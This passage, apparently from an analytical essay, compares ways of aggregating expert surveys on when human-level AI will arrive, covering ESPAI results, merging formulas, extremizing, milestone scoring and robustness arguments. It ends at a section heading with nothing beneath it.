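Pooling has a practical advantage over quoting 2047 alone because it lets the FAOL answers affect the headline. Publishing both dates with their definitions does this too, without assuming that the questions mean the same thing.

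### The date of the survey

The ESPAI rounds kept the HLMI and FAOL definitions, which makes it possible to follow both dates over eight years.

| Fieldwork | HLMI, 50% year | Years away | FAOL, 50% year | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

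The first three rows come from Grace and colleagues, and the last comes from Portfolio's press report on the newest round. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* announces the same results but doesn't give the median years, so for now the press report is the only source for 2042 and 2098. Portfolio also gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. Adding the 37-year wait to 2022 gives 2059, so the difference probably comes from rounding.

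The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the wider set of venues in 2023 probably doesn't explain the 13-year drop. They also found the drop highly significant among respondents in the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.0001).

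Even the later of the two formats in 2023 gave a shorter wait, at 34 years, than the two formats combined in 2022, at 37. But comparing the combined figure from one round with a single format from the next would show a drop of between three and 20 years, depending on the format. The table leaves out the 2019 survey because its definition and merging formula both differ from ESPAI's.

Between 2022 and 2023, researchers revised their forecasts for specific tasks much less than their forecasts for HLMI. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, the predicted date moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the expected wait for HLMI shrank by about a third. The 2019 survey also found no significant correlation between a person's HLMI date and their milestone dates. This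 suggests that people don't arrive at an HLMI date by adding up forecasts for particular abilities. They may rely more on a general sense of how fast the field is moving, which the launch of ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys could have changed quickly.

The FAOL median moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, while the HLMI median moved one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the FAOL median moved 48 years earlier, a drop that was also statistically significant in the fixed-probabilities format (p = 0.0052). Because the FAOL curve is flat, these swings look more dramatic than they are.

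All of these comparisons are between different groups of people. Only the 2019 survey's panel of 49 provides data on the same individuals over time. Their combined 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076 over three years, while the 50% years for the full samples differed by only two. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in the panel's combined curve. When they tested the raw answers by format, the fixed-years half showed a shift (p = 0.03) and the fixed-probabilities half did not (p = 0.86). Because the panel was small and they ran several tests, this is only weak evidence that those researchers had become more pessimistic.

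Surveys also take a long time to reach readers. In early 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still gave 2047 as the result of the most recent large expert survey. That was the latest published result, but AI Impacts had collected the answers behind the 2042 figure more than a year earlier. Those answers were 21 months old when the figure appeared.

### People who may mean "never"

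Gamma curves eventually rise to 100%, even for respondents who think HLMI might never arrive. This barely affects the median for respondents who state a 50% year, because that year already reflects their doubts. It matters much more when the 50% year is later than any year the respondent's answers cover.

Take a respondent who gives the median answers to the FAOL question in the fixed-years format, which were 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Two curves fit these answers about equally well:

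| Curve | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma, shape 2, scale 94 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 158 years away |
| Gamma, shape 2, scale 42, multiplied by 0.3 | 0.7% | 2.5% | 10.0% | none |

The second curve describes someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that FAOL will ever happen. Every answer is within about 0.7 percentage points of both curves, so we can't tell from the data which one describes her beliefs. The ordinary analysis still assigns her a 50% year late in the twenty-second century, though she may not think the probability will ever reach 50%. Many of the FAOL answers are like hers, which is a further reason to distrust 2116 as an exact date. This problem affects HLMI much less, because the median respondent in each format gave a 50% chance within 40 years.

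Survey organisers can avoid the problem by asking separately whether the event will happen and, if so, when. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of this kind, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people with strong forecasting records. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments.

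It is tempting to set 2050 beside ESPAI's 2047 or 2042, but 2050 leaves out the scenarios in which AGI doesn't arrive in time. To put them back, take a forecaster who holds both median views and multiply:

$$P(T\le t)=0.8\times F_{\text{cond}}(t)\qquad\text{for } t \text{ before } 2100$$

Here $F_{\text{cond}}(t)$ is the chance of arrival by year $t$, given arrival before 2100. In 2050 it is 50%, so the unconditional chance is only 40%. For the unconditional chance to reach 50%, the conditional curve has to reach

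$$F_{\text{cond}}(t)=\frac{0.5}{0.8}=0.625$$

The forecaster's unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, by an amount that depends on the shape of the conditional curve. If the remaining half of the conditional probability were spread evenly from 2050 to 2100, the curve would rise one percentage point a year and pass 62.5% in about 2062. If more of it fell in the earlier decades, as seems likely, the date would be earlier. The correction grows quickly as the forecaster's probability of arrival before 2100 falls. At 60%, the conditional curve would have to reach 83%. Below 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100.

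This arithmetic is valid for one person but not strictly for a panel, because the product of two medians is generally not the median of the products. Suppose three panelists give chances of 50%, 80% and 95% that AGI arrives before 2100. Assuming that it does, the same three, in the same order, give chances of 50%, 90% and 30% that it arrives by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' unconditional chances for 2050 are 25%, 72% and 28.5%, and the median of those is 28.5%. Taking the median shape and the median scale separately causes the same kind of error. Multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median avoids it.

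One can instead make the ESPAI figure conditional on arrival before 2100. The published 2023 curve for HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, so the chance of arrival before 2100 is a little under 80%, close to the panel's figure for AGI. The conditional median is the year when the full curve reaches half of that, just under 40%, which is around 2040. Conditioning alone thus makes the 2023 date about seven years earlier, and the like-for-like medians are roughly 2040 for ESPAI and 2050 for the panel.

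The panel gave the later date even though its members answered two and a half years afterwards, by which time ESPAI respondents had moved toward earlier dates. The definitions may explain some of this. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Excluding manual work should make this easier to reach than HLMI, but the standard for everything else is high. Most panelists must also agree that AGI exists, which could take years of argument after the capability arrives. The panel includes economists and policy researchers, whereas ESPAI invites only people who have published AI papers. We can't tell from the published medians how much, if at all, each of these differences matters.

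### The effects side by side

The table lists the effects in order of size and includes the merging formula and the curve family for comparison. The conditional figure for 2023 is the rough estimate above. The pooled date also uses different individual curves and a different merging formula, but most of its 26-year shift comes from including the FAOL answers. The differences can't be added together because each is measured from a particular version of the forecast.

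| Choice | Forecast | 50% years compared | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve family and fitting loss | HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | nearly identical | very small |
| Merging formula | HLMI, 2016 | 2058 and 2061 | 3 years |
| Counting only arrival before 2100 | HLMI, 2023 | about 2040 and 2047 | about 7 years |
| Survey date, one round to the next | HLMI, 2022 and 2023 | 2060 and 2047 | 13 years |
| Question format | HLMI, 2023 | 2040 and 2057 | 17 years |
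| Survey date, first round to latest | HLMI, 2016 and December 2024 | 2061 and 2042 | 19 years |
| Pooling the two definitions | HLMI alone and HLMI with FAOL, 2023 | 2047 and 2073 | 26 years |
| Definition | HLMI and FAOL, 2023 | 2047 and 2116 | 69 years |

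## Does any method forecast better than the others?

Changing the merging formula moved the 2016 HLMI year by only three years but some milestone dates by as much as eleven. The natural way to choose between formulas is to compare their accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known, but so far none is clearly best. One of the best-supported ways to improve an average of forecasts would usually leave the 50% year unchanged.

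### The evidence for median parameters

Zhang and colleagues cited two works as evidence that the median-parameters method gives more accurate forecasts. One is a 2020 paper by Tidwell, Wallsten and Moore on forecasting continuous quantities. The other is Tidwell's 2017 dissertation, *Evaluating Methods for Modeling and Aggregating Continuous Distributions of Forecaster Belief*, which compared ways of collecting, modelling and combining forecasts of when something will happen. AI timelines are forecasts of this kind, but Tidwell could only score events that resolved before the dissertation was complete, so the horizons were presumably much shorter than the decades in an HLMI forecast.

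Some of Tidwell's results support the usual survey procedure. Accurate curves needed only a few answers per person, and least-squares fitting worked best for individuals. There was less support for using gamma curves, which matched people's answers more closely than exponential curves but gave worse forecasts. Tidwell attributes this to overfitting, where the more flexible curve follows accidental details of someone's answers as well as their real beliefs.

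If analysts fitted an exponential curve to every respondent's answers, the curves would differ only in scale, and the curve with the median parameter would match the pointwise median. But exponentials describe long-range views badly. The imagined researcher gave 8, 25 and 60 years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. An exponential curve through her 50% year reaches 10% in under 4 years and 90% after 83.

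For groups, Tidwell got the best results from a mixture of the forecasters' distributions, fitted with a Bayesian model. The mean-probabilities method also produces a mixture, though a much simpler one. The result doesn't show whether averaging probabilities works better than taking median parameters, the comparison that matters for the 2019 survey, but it gives no particular reason to prefer the median.

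Group forecasts were also more accurate when each person got their own randomly chosen cut points (the dates or values that divide up the possible answers). People's probabilities depend partly on how a question divides up the possibilities, and varying the divisions helps to average out that error. ESPAI's organisers could easily try this by varying the 10, 20 and 40 years from one respondent to the next. Tidwell also warns that when an event happens long after the last date in the question, the forecast depends heavily on the model, so we should be cautious about calling it the crowd's belief.

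### Why averages are too cautious

Zhang and colleagues also argued that averages of probabilities tend to be too close to 50%, a point they took from *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). Suppose the evidence supports odds of 19 to 1, or 95%. One forecaster gets this right, one overstates the odds by a factor of four, and one understates them by the same factor. Their probabilities are 95%, 98.7% and 82.6%. The average is only 92%, because the understatement lowers the probability by more than the overstatement raises it.

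Baron and colleagues point out that the median doesn't have this problem, and arguably neither does the mean of the log odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of odds. Both give 95% here.

Averages are also too cautious because forecasters know different things. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each then sees a separate piece of evidence that favours the event by 4 to 1. Each says 80%, so their average is also 80%. Someone who had seen both pieces would multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or about 94%. If both people had seen the same evidence, 80% would be right.

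A common remedy is to push the average towards whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer, which forecasters call *extremizing*. One version raises the odds to a power:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a},\qquad a>1$$

With $a=2$, which is only an example, the published 2023 HLMI curve would change like this:

| Year | Published probability | After extremizing |
|---|---|---|
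| 2027 | 10% | 1% |
| 2031 | 20% | 6% |
| 2047 | 50% | 50% |
| 2110 | 80% | 94% |

A probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 1 raised to any power is still 1. The 50% year therefore stays at 2047 whatever power we use, while the chance of HLMI by 2031 falls by more than two thirds. Even very strong evidence for this kind of extremizing would not show whether 2047 is a good median.

There is a complication. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* reports that many studies found significant gains from extremizing, but adds that the adjustment should, more precisely, move forecasts away from a *prior probability*, meaning the probability one would give before hearing from the forecasters. The version above assumes a prior of 50%. With prior odds of $o_0$, it becomes

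$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=o_0\left(\frac{p/(1-p)}{o_0}\right)^{a}$$

The median now moves. If the prior for the years in question is 20% and $a$ is 2, the new curve reaches 50% where the old one reaches 33%, in about 2038. If the prior is 80%, it reaches 50% where the old one reaches 67%, in about 2080. (Both dates assume straight lines between the published points.) I know of no obvious way to choose this prior for HLMI, and the choice could easily matter more than whether to average or take a median.

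It is also unclear how much to extremize AI researchers' forecasts. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) shows that the best amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Respondents to these surveys publish at the same few conferences and presumably read many of the same papers, so their information probably overlaps a lot, which weakens the case for extremizing their forecasts heavily.

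Another difficulty is choosing $a$. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* cites good results on a collection of geopolitical questions, but objects that the method gives the analyst an extra number to adjust. With hundreds of resolved questions, one can estimate $a$ and test it on new ones, but nobody can do this with forecasts of HLMI. Sometimes the right adjustment may even be in the other direction, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls "anti-extremizing".

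More elaborate formulas might improve on the ones in these surveys. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many ways of combining expert judgements and found that most beat both the simple average and the median. But most were about equally accurate, so a long search for the best one may gain little.

### When extreme answers are wrong

The geometric mean of odds avoids the drift towards the middle, but it gives a lot of weight to extreme answers. Adamczewski finds that weighting appealing in theory, provided the extreme answers can be taken at face value. He worries that the people who gave them may be much more overconfident than the other respondents.

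The milestone answers show how one answer of 0% can distort the geometric mean of odds. In 2016, 17 people gave probabilities for AI winning at poker within 10, 20 and 50 years. Their median for 10 years was 70%, but one of them gave 0% for both 10 and 20 years. AI won about three years later. Taken literally, that person's answer would have forced the group's geometric mean of odds to 0% until 2036, whatever the other 16 answered.

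The opposite mistake occurred too. In 2019, at least one of 21 respondents gave a 100% chance that AI would beat the best people at Angry Birds within a year, which would have made the combined forecast 100%. AI still hadn't beaten them when Zhang and colleagues wrote in June 2022.

These are only two answers, and a cap on extreme probabilities would have made both less extreme. But they show why plain averaging, which limits the effect of a careless answer, may do better than its critics expect.

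### Two milestones that came early

By January 2022, AI had reached two of the 2016 milestones. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em poker, in work published in July 2019. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. These are the two methods' 50% years:

| Milestone | Survey | Date of the result | Median parameters | Mean probabilities |
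|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2016 | July 2019 | 2021.4 | 2020.1 |
| Win at Atari | 2016 | March 2020 | 2033.7 | 2025.3 |
| Win at Atari | 2019 | March 2020 | 2024.3 | 2023.0 |

All six forecast dates are too late, and the mean-probabilities method comes closer each time. The difference is small for poker but large for the 2016 Atari forecast, where the median-parameters method misses by more than 13 years and the mean-probabilities method by about five.

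The methods differ even more when compared by probability. Interpolating between the published mean-probabilities dates gives AI about a 28% chance of winning at Atari by March 2020. A gamma curve through the median-parameters dates gives only 2% or 3%, which makes the result much more surprising.

AI reached these milestones early, which always favours whichever method gave the earlier date. For the 2016 answers, mean probabilities gave the earlier 50% year on 16 of 20 milestones, so this result doesn't show that averaging is the better method. A fair test has to include the milestones that AI hadn't reached.

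### Scoring all twenty

Zhang and colleagues made such a test for median parameters. They took each milestone's probability of arriving by 1 January 2022 and simulated the outcomes 10,000 times. In the simulations, an average of 3.92 milestones from the 2016 survey arrived, with a 95% range of 1 to 7. Two actually arrived, which is lower than the average but not significantly different. For the 2019 survey, they expected 1.65 and observed one.

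They don't report the same test for mean probabilities, but we can approximate it from their tables. If we estimate each milestone's probability from the published 25%, 50% and 75% dates and add up the probabilities, we get about seven expected arrivals for the 2016 answers. The same procedure gives about 3.9 for median parameters, which matches the published figure. With these mean probabilities, and if the milestones were independent, the chance of two or fewer arrivals would have been only about 1%.

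Mean probabilities did better than median parameters on Atari and poker but worse on the whole list. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, gives the same ranking for the whole list. It is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. On these approximate probabilities, median parameters scores 0.11 and mean probabilities 0.15. Giving every milestone a 10% chance would have scored 0.09, better than either, though nobody in 2016 could have known to choose 10%.

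I would not put much weight on this result either, because respondents in 2016 estimated when each milestone would be feasible, but the count of two includes only milestones that someone had achieved and made public. A milestone that was feasible in 2021 but that no lab had pursued counts as a failed forecast when it should count as a success. This error penalizes the method with the earlier dates most.

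Zhang and colleagues thought several milestones might already be feasible. Language models had improved quickly, but the researchers knew of nobody who had tested recent ones against the survey's benchmarks for essays or for reading a passage aloud like a voice actor. DeepMind's AlphaStar came close to the StarCraft milestone, ranking in the top 0.15% of players on the European server without beating the very best. It was hard to tell whether Angry Birds was too difficult or whether no large lab had tried it, since the competition had drawn mostly academic teams with less computing power.

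Reclassifying just two tasks reverses the ranking. If writing simple Python code and grouping unseen objects are counted as feasible for AI by January 2022, the scores become about 0.19 for median parameters and 0.17 for mean probabilities. The ranking therefore depends on a judgement about what labs *could* have done, which no list of published results can settle.

### What the later milestones can test

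The 2022 count is now old, and AI has become much better at language, programming and mathematics since then. Under median parameters, nine of the twenty milestones from 2016 are more likely than not to be reached by the end of 2026. Under mean probabilities, fifteen are. The six additional milestones are winning at Atari, writing simple Python code, grouping unseen objects, recognising an object from one image, explaining moves in a computer game, and assembling any LEGO set.

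These six milestones are the most informative to check because the methods disagree about them. The Atari milestone favours mean probabilities. The Python milestone almost certainly does too, since the task is to write a simple algorithm such as Quicksort, and current language models routinely write much longer programs. The full wording adds that the system is given a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the LEGO milestone, which needs a robot that can physically build any set from the instructions.

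Translation, history essays and text to speech are less useful for comparing the two methods' accuracy. Both methods give 50% years between 2024 and 2026 for these tasks, so no outcome would favor one method much over the other.

The mathematical milestones are more useful for judging the respondents than for comparing the methods. For matching the best entrants in the Putnam contest, the 2016 dates are 2060 by median parameters and 2050 by mean probabilities. If AI does this in 2026, those dates will be 34 and 24 years too late, and both errors will be much larger than the ten-year gap between the methods. The 2019 dates, 2031 and 2032, would be only five and six years too late, so repeating the survey three years later would have improved the forecast more than changing the method.

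Theorem proving needs more care because the standard is high. AI must come up with theorems publishable in top mathematics journals and prove them "routinely and autonomously". One impressive proof of a theorem people had chosen wouldn't be enough.

The Top 40 song milestone raises the feasibility problem again. Under the 2019 wording, someone has to release the song and enough people have to listen to it. Under the 2016 wording, someone has to judge whether a lab could have produced such a hit within a year, even if none tried. The methods disagree sharply on the 2016 date, giving 2039 and 2028, but people may find it hard to agree on when the event happened.

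Even a complete score would provide less evidence than twenty independent results. Better language models improve translation, essay writing and coding at about the same time, so one unforeseen advance can make many forecasts wrong. The simulation treats milestones as independent, so its range of 1 to 7 is probably too narrow. A method that forecasts milestones well would also not necessarily forecast HLMI well, since people's dates for the two showed no significant correlation.

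### The first check on HLMI

In the 2016 forecasts, mean probabilities gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and median parameters gave it 2%. HLMI hasn't arrived, which slightly favours median parameters. The two methods had given this outcome probabilities of 90% and 98%, a ratio of about 1.09, so someone who started out thinking the methods equally good should now favour median parameters by 52% to 48%.

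The eventual arrival date would be a stronger test of the whole curves, though still only one event. A very early or very late arrival would favour the flatter mean-probabilities curve, and one near the middle would favour the steeper curve. The date would hardly test the medians. If HLMI arrived in 2040, the 2058 forecast would be off by 18 years and the 2061 forecast by 21, and we would mainly learn that the respondents expected HLMI too late.

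## What does agreement between the methods show, and what does it not show?

Past accuracy doesn't clearly favour any one merging formula, so part of the case for a published arrival year is that the formulas give nearly the same one. Written out, the argument from agreement runs roughly like this:

1. Several reasonable methods, applied to the same HLMI answers, give 50% years within a few years of each other.
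2. When reasonable methods give nearly the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on which of them the analyst picked.
3. So the 50% year reflects what the respondents believe.
4. What AI researchers believe about HLMI is a good guide to when it will arrive.
5. So there is about a 50% chance that HLMI will arrive by that year.

Zhang and colleagues report that the 50% years stayed close and ask readers to be careful with the far end of the curve. They don't claim that this closeness is a reason to expect HLMI around 2060, a conclusion that depends on all five steps.

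Step 1 is true of HLMI but not of many of the 2016 milestones. It also depends on which methods count as reasonable. Averaging the 50% years from the 2023 survey would put HLMI in 3333, and analysts rightly leave that method out because a few huge answers dominate the average. But dropping a method because its year was far from the others would be a mistake, since the remaining methods would then be bound to agree.

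Steps 2 and 3 support the modest claim that no single formula produced the headline year. This matters especially for 2019, when the team departed from its published plan. But step 3 also includes the stronger claim that the year reflects what respondents *believe*. In 2023, one randomly chosen half of the sample was asked for dates and the other for probabilities, and their 50% points were 17 years apart. So even an accurate summary of the answers may not describe anyone's settled view.

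Step 4 connects the survey to the world, and the agreement gives it no support at all.

### When agreement between models counts

Biologists and philosophers have argued about what can be inferred from agreement between models since 1966, when the ecologist Richard Levins published *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. Any usable model of a population leaves a lot out, so Levins proposed studying the same problem with several models that simplify it in different ways. He reasoned that a result they all share is less likely to come from any one simplification.

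Independence is hard to establish. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981), the philosopher William Wimsatt turned Levins's idea into a general test, arguing that we have good reason to trust something if we can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. He also showed that the test can mislead when methods agree because they share assumptions, which he called pseudo-robustness. In his example, a series of mathematical models had implied that natural selection between groups of animals is too weak to matter much. The biologist Michael Wade found that these models shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection. One was that migrants from all the groups mix in a common pool before founding new groups, which removes much of the difference between groups that selection would act on.

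The timeline methods have even more in common than those models did. They all start from the same people's answers, and most also use the same gamma curves. If the respondents expect HLMI forty years too late, every formula will give a date about forty years too late.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticized Levins's argument in 1993. They wrote that if one of the models is true and all of them imply a result, the result must be true. But Levins's models are all false by his own account, and it isn't obvious why several false models should be more convincing than one. Agreement can't show whether a set of models includes a true one. The models may also agree because they share a feature that has no counterpart in the world.

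The one case that Orzack and Sober accept, in which one of the models is known to be true, can't arise for the merging formulas. A formula such as "take the average at each year" is a rule for summarising, so it can't be true or false in the way that a gamma curve can be right or wrong about a person's beliefs.

Levins replied in the same journal that the purpose is to separate what follows from the models' common core from what follows from their particular simplifications. Write $C$ for the core, $V_1$, $V_2$ and so on for the parts that differ, and $R$ for the result:

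$$C\wedge V_1\Rightarrow R,\qquad C\wedge V_2\Rightarrow R,\qquad\ldots$$

If the $V$s cover every possibility, then $R$ follows from $C$ alone. If they cover only many of the possibilities, we have some reason to suspect that it does. Either way, we need separate evidence for $C$. Michael Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2006) likewise treats the result of such an exercise as a conditional: if the core holds, then, other things being equal, so does the result.

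The survey analyses share the answers and some of the steps, but use different formulas to merge the answers. Their agreement shows only that, given these answers, a reasonable summary puts the 50% year at about 2060. The LOESS curve for 2019 and Adamczewski's alternative curves for 2023 improve on this by also varying the gamma assumption, which the other analyses share. Varying the answers would require surveying the same people again or surveying others.

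In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Jonah Schupbach argues that another method adds support if it could have exposed a rival explanation of the result and didn't. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water, one explanation was that they were alive. Repeating the observation with more pollen would not have tested this, so he needed something lifeless, and particles of rock jiggled too. For a headline year, the rival explanations include the merging formula, the gamma fit, the wording of the question, the choice of respondents, and a mistake common to the whole field. Changing the merging formula tests only the first of these, so once three or four formulas have agreed, a tenth would add hardly anything.

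### The analyses nobody varied

Statisticians and psychologists have a related practice called multiverse analysis, which Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016). Turning raw data into a result requires many choices, such as what to exclude and how to code the rest, and often several options are defensible. Steegen and colleagues proposed running the analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and showing the whole spread of results.

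Defensible analyses of the same data can disagree widely. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The small gap between the HLMI medians is therefore a real finding, because the methods could have produced very different medians. But even if all 29 teams had agreed, any flaw in how the records measured skin tone would have affected all their results.

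A multiverse analysis of the 2023 survey might include two definitions, two question formats, four merging formulas and three families of curve, which makes 48 analyses. Combining the formats and fixing the definition leaves 12, which differ only in formula and curve. Those 12 can give similar years even when the other combinations give years that are decades apart.

One could object that some of the 48 don't belong in the multiverse. Del Giudice and Gangestad argue in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (2021) that a multiverse should contain only equally good ways of answering the same question. Including worse options, or options that answer a different question, inflates the spread and makes a robust result look unreliable. It is therefore reasonable to keep HLMI and FAOL separate, because respondents may have taken them to be different events.

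The question format is much harder to exclude. ESPAI's organisers assign it at random and define the event identically in both versions, so the choice of format is clearly arbitrary. The choice of merging formula is less clearly arbitrary, because an average and a median describe different features of a group. A fair account of the 2023 result would therefore put the HLMI median somewhere between 2040 and 2057, a much wider range than the formulas alone produce.

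### Three kinds of uncertainty

Let $X_j$ be the 50% year that method $j$ gives. We can split it into four parts:

$$X_j=y+B+S+e_j$$

Here $y$ is the year that a perfectly informed and careful forecaster would give, $B$ is the error that AI researchers share as a group, $S$ is the error from surveying only some of them, and $e_j$ is what the method adds. All the methods use the same respondents, so $B$ and $S$ are roughly the same for each. Subtracting one method from another gives

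$$X_1-X_2\approx e_1-e_2$$

The shared error and the sampling error cancel when we subtract one method's estimate from another's. Two methods that differ by three years would still differ by about three years if the researchers' forecasts were wrong by forty years.

A bootstrap interval measures only **sampling error**, which is small for HLMI. Probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, so their standard deviation can't exceed 50 percentage points. With 1,714 respondents, the standard error of the average is at most $50/\sqrt{1714}$, or 1.2 points, and a 95% interval extends at most about 2.4 points either way. The average of the raw 2023 answers rises by about one point a year between the 20-year and 40-year horizons, so 2.4 points correspond to two or three years. For FAOL, with 774 respondents, the 95% interval extends at most about 3.5 points either way. Because the FAOL curve is much flatter,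 that could mean about eight years on the early side and considerably more on the late side. These calculations assume that the respondents are a random sample of the population, which a bootstrap can't check.

**Disagreement among experts** is separate from error in the headline year, though it is often what readers most want to know about. On Adamczewski's pooled curve, which combines HLMI and FAOL, the middle half of respondents gave between a 1% and a 60% chance of automation by 2048, and between a 25% and a 100% chance by 2103. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire chart, so he draws only the middle half, the widest band he found informative. Unlike the bootstrap interval, this band wouldn't narrow with a larger sample.

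Mixing two questions and two formats explains some of that spread, but certainly not all of it. In the fixed-years half of the 2023 sample, everyone who forecast the automation of retail sales had the same wording and horizons, yet the middle half of their answers for 2043 ran from 30% to 90%. Wide disagreement also appears outside ESPAI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous mathematical problems) by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

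**Error shared by all the respondents** is the hardest to see, because it appears in no chart of the answers. Even a small amount of it limits what a large sample can do. Suppose each person's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two people's errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error of $n$ people is then

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}$$

which is the same as for $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$ people with unrelated errors. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 1,714 respondents are worth about ten independent ones. If it is 0.3, they are worth about three. Nobody knows the true value for HLMI, but the respondents share too much information for it to be zero.

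In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, for example, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Mostly only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, and only slightly. Averaging the forecasts of superforecasters, the public and AI experts would not have removed the error, because all three groups erred in the same direction.

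That doesn't justify moving every HLMI date earlier. Todd scored forecasts over 18 months, and errors over decades could be quite different. The bias may not always be in the same direction either, since somewhat fewer of the 2016 milestones had arrived by January 2022 than forecast.

The choice of respondents can also introduce a shared error. Zhang and colleagues found that people who answered their 2019 survey had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it) than people who didn't, and were more likely to work at universities. They saw no sign of worrying bias overall, but where people work may matter for this subject. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from frontier laboratories and universities in August and September 2025. The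 university researchers were more sceptical of scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development explosively. This is a reason to think that a different mix of employers would shift an HLMI median, though we can't estimate by how many years from 25 interviews. No merging formula can correct for the missing answers of people who never received the questionnaire.

### Forecasts that start from something else

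Agreement would be more impressive between sources with different inputs, such as forecasters chosen for their past accuracy, websites that pool users' forecasts, and models that extrapolate trends in computing or AI performance.

The table lists the newest ESPAI date with some of these. Most of the 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts make and discuss forecasts over four months. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the tournament's results on AI. In 2024, the research group Convergence Analysis reviewed timeline forecasts, including one from Epoch, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Metaculus is a website that pools its users' forecasts, and its values in the table come from its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

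| Forecast | Made | Event | 50% year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI respondents | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 | Portfolio |
| Institute's panel, experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Institute's panel, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
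| Tournament, experts | October 2022 | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test | 2046 | Hadshar |
| Tournament, superforecasters | October 2022 | Same | 2060 | Hadshar |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | Metaculus |
| Metaculus users | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | Metaculus |
| Cotra's model | 2020 | AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution | 2050 | Hadshar |
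| Epoch's Direct Approach | 2023 | Transformative AI, through automated science | 2033 | Convergence Analysis |

Even the forecasts from the last two years are far apart. Counting from October 2026, the Metaculus date for a general AI system is six years away, ESPAI's is more than fifteen, and the panel's are more than twenty. This spread is much larger than the one the merging formulas produced for HLMI.

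Definitions explain some of the gap between the Metaculus and ESPAI dates. A system can pass a fixed list of tests long before machines do every job more cheaply than people, so the Metaculus dates should be earlier. The tournament shows how much definitions can matter even within the same group. Superforecasters who also filled in a follow-up survey had given a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and about 75% for 2100. A straight line between those points passes 40% before 2070. In the follow-up, superforecasters gave only 13% for AGI by 2070 when the definition required cheap AI to replace human labour fully or to transform the economy just as deeply. They gave 3.8% for a year in which the world economy outgrows its previous peak by more than 15%. The number of respondents wasn't exactly the same for both sets of answers, and the follow-up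 offered no reward for accuracy, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a drop.

### Agreement inside a model, and between models

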